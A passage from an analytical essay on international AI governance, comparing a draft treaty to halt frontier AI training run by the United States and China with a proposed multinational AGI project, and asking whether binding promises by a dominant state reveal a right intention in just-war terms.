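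In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) share Katzke and Futerman's worry that an American project to control AI everywhere could end in an authoritarian seizure of power. They would prefer countries to build an "off switch" together before it is needed. The switch would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work.

An international institution could resolve the dilemma by taking over enforcement, but only if it could stop the former monopolist as well as everyone else. Otherwise the monopolist would still be in charge, and the institution would just approve its decisions. The former monopolist might keep some of the practical work, such as disabling a secret data centre, provided that others decide when to do it and can check what it does with its own chips.

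### A treaty run by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than it took to train some models near the state of the art in August 2025, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical staff's decisions.

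The draft's limits on the use of force also come close to making right intention a legal requirement. Members could sabotage or bomb a project that was breaking the rules, but only as a last resort and not as a pretext for "territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives". A state that used force would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it would have to stop once the coalition verified that the danger was over. If an intervener signed such a statement before its strike, others could hold it to specific commitments. The United States has made no such commitments about its chip controls.

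The treaty is weaker against its leading members. The Council reviews each use of force, but if it needs a consensus to condemn one, the United States could presumably block a finding against itself. It could also block a surprise inspection of its sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both leading members run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical staff learn. Scher and colleagues also suggest that each could install kill switches in the other's data centres. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips, and would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

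These arrangements assume two powers that can hurt each other. If one has just wrecked the other's data centres, a seat on the Council is worth much less to the loser. The treaty also mainly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone has built a dangerous system. An intervening state that already had such a system could stop training, obey most of the rules and keep using it while the treaty stopped everyone else from building one as capable. A handover would therefore also need a rule putting existing advanced models under joint control.

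The draft describes how the halt might end but leaves the details open. Researchers would need to have years of success in solving AI alignment problems and to agree that their methods work. Ending the halt would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. But both Council members would have to consent, so either could prolong the halt to protect a lead.

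### A shared project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes instead that several countries build AGI together. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but respected the limits would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

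The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so the Americans would have to persuade at least five others. But the others could never outvote the Americans, so they could not make the project stop or punish the United States against its will.

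The physical safeguards are stronger than the voting rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. These safeguards would make it much harder for the United States to take over the project once the project had built AGI. The United States could still try to build a separate system, but the other founders would have time to notice and could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment.

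Forethought openly tells Americans that the plan would let them "entrench" their dominance in AI through a monopoly they would largely control. This appeal may be the only way to get them to agree, and it doesn't necessarily make the plan bad for anyone else. But it means that an observer could conclude little about American motives from the decision to join.

The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent. When the United States and its allies set up Intelsat, an organisation for communications satellites, in 1964, the Americans had 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that their share would not fall below 50.5%. In return for a quick agreement on good terms, they promised to renegotiate. The permanent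 agreement of 1973 capped their share at 40% and took the management of the system away from an American company.

In this case, the United States was dominant and gave up control by agreement, but it still needed its partners. Satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries, and the United States wanted those countries' goodwill in the Cold War. A country with a decisive advantage in AI might need neither. It would also renegotiate after gaining that advantage, when its partners had the least bargaining power. It would be safer to agree, before anyone builds AGI, that the American share will fall to 40% on a fixed date, and that the founders will keep their parts of the weights until the share has fallen.

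### Whether a binding promise shows a good intention

A binding promise shows what an actor will do, but the numerical example suggests that it may reveal nothing about the actor's motives. Restrained and aggressive governments both accept the penalty of 70 because both want to avoid a war.

That changes if nobody can threaten the United States. Suppose its rival has lost its data centres and can't fight. An aggressive United States now gets 60 if it makes no promise and 0 if it binds itself, so it refuses. A restrained one gets 0 either way, so it loses nothing by promising. A binding promise is therefore good evidence of intention if the country making it could safely have refused, but poor evidence if that country was trying to avoid an attack or sanctions. Other countries should still demand the promise while they have the power to, because protection is worth more to them than information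 about American motives.

For many purposes, the promise is also a good substitute for a right intention. Someone who cares about the intervener's intention only as a guide to its future conduct should prefer an unbreakable promise to good intentions, which can change. Someone who agrees with Aquinas that a depraved intention makes a war wrong will be less satisfied, because a dominator that agrees to a penalty for breaking the promise and then strikes has still acted for the wrong reason. Steinhoff's weaker requirement is that leaders know and respect the conditions that justify a war. It is uncertain whether this dominator meets it, because it respects its limits only out of fear of the penalty.

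The timing of the promise affects the intention behind the strike as well as the promise's value as evidence. People can wish for things they know to be impossible, but they can't seriously intend them. A minister who knows the treasury is empty may long for a new palace without planning to build one. Similarly, if the intervener bound itself before the strike and its leaders believe the promise will hold, they may still wish to rule the world, but they can't be striking as the first step of a plan to do so. On Mill's view, that plan would have been part of their intention. Such a promise therefore removes the worst part of the intention but leaves the motive unchanged. A promise made after the strike can't change the intention behind it, though it may show that the leaders have changed their minds.

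Such a promise works only for what it covers. A government that has bound itself not to dominate other countries can still plan to keep them from advanced AI permanently and charge them whatever it likes. Right intention rules out fighting for gain as well as for domination, so the government would also have to bind itself to give up the monopoly.

### Whether a protector could refuse to be bound

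A well-meaning government could reasonably turn down a bond whose automatic penalty might go off by mistake and shut down data centres that hospitals depend on, or leave the country defenceless. If the penalty had a 2% chance each year of going off by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 18%.

The United States might also worry about what other countries would ask for next. Patell and Guest note that once it can make binding promises about AI, its adversaries may try to force it into unreasonable ones. A promise to respect their independence seems fair, but they might also demand that it never defend an ally. And if the United States promised never to strike first, it could not stop the next reckless AI project. It would want an exception for such projects if it meant to protect other countries, but also if it meant to dominate them and planned to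 abuse the exception.

Leaders may also have honest worries about making the promise permanent. If they have misunderstood the problem, a rule that nobody can change would force their successors to repeat the mistake. Voters may object that one government has no right to bind all later ones.

These objections are to particular terms, and each suggests a different offer. A government that fears false alarms could propose a slower penalty, with time for foreign inspectors to examine the evidence. If it needs to be able to strike again, it could let other countries decide when the exception applies. If it thinks a permanent rule is unwise, it could accept one that ends after ten years unless the countries it protects vote to renew it. Refusing the first offer is therefore weak evidence of a bad intention. The evidence is much stronger if the government also refuses versions that answer its objections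 and proposes no alternative.

A protector should also want some kind of bond for its own reasons. The type shift worries foreigners because they can't know who will govern the United States in ten years, and the current president doesn't know either. Even a president who halted a rival's AI to protect people and is certain of never abusing the monopoly will have to hand it to a successor who might abuse it.
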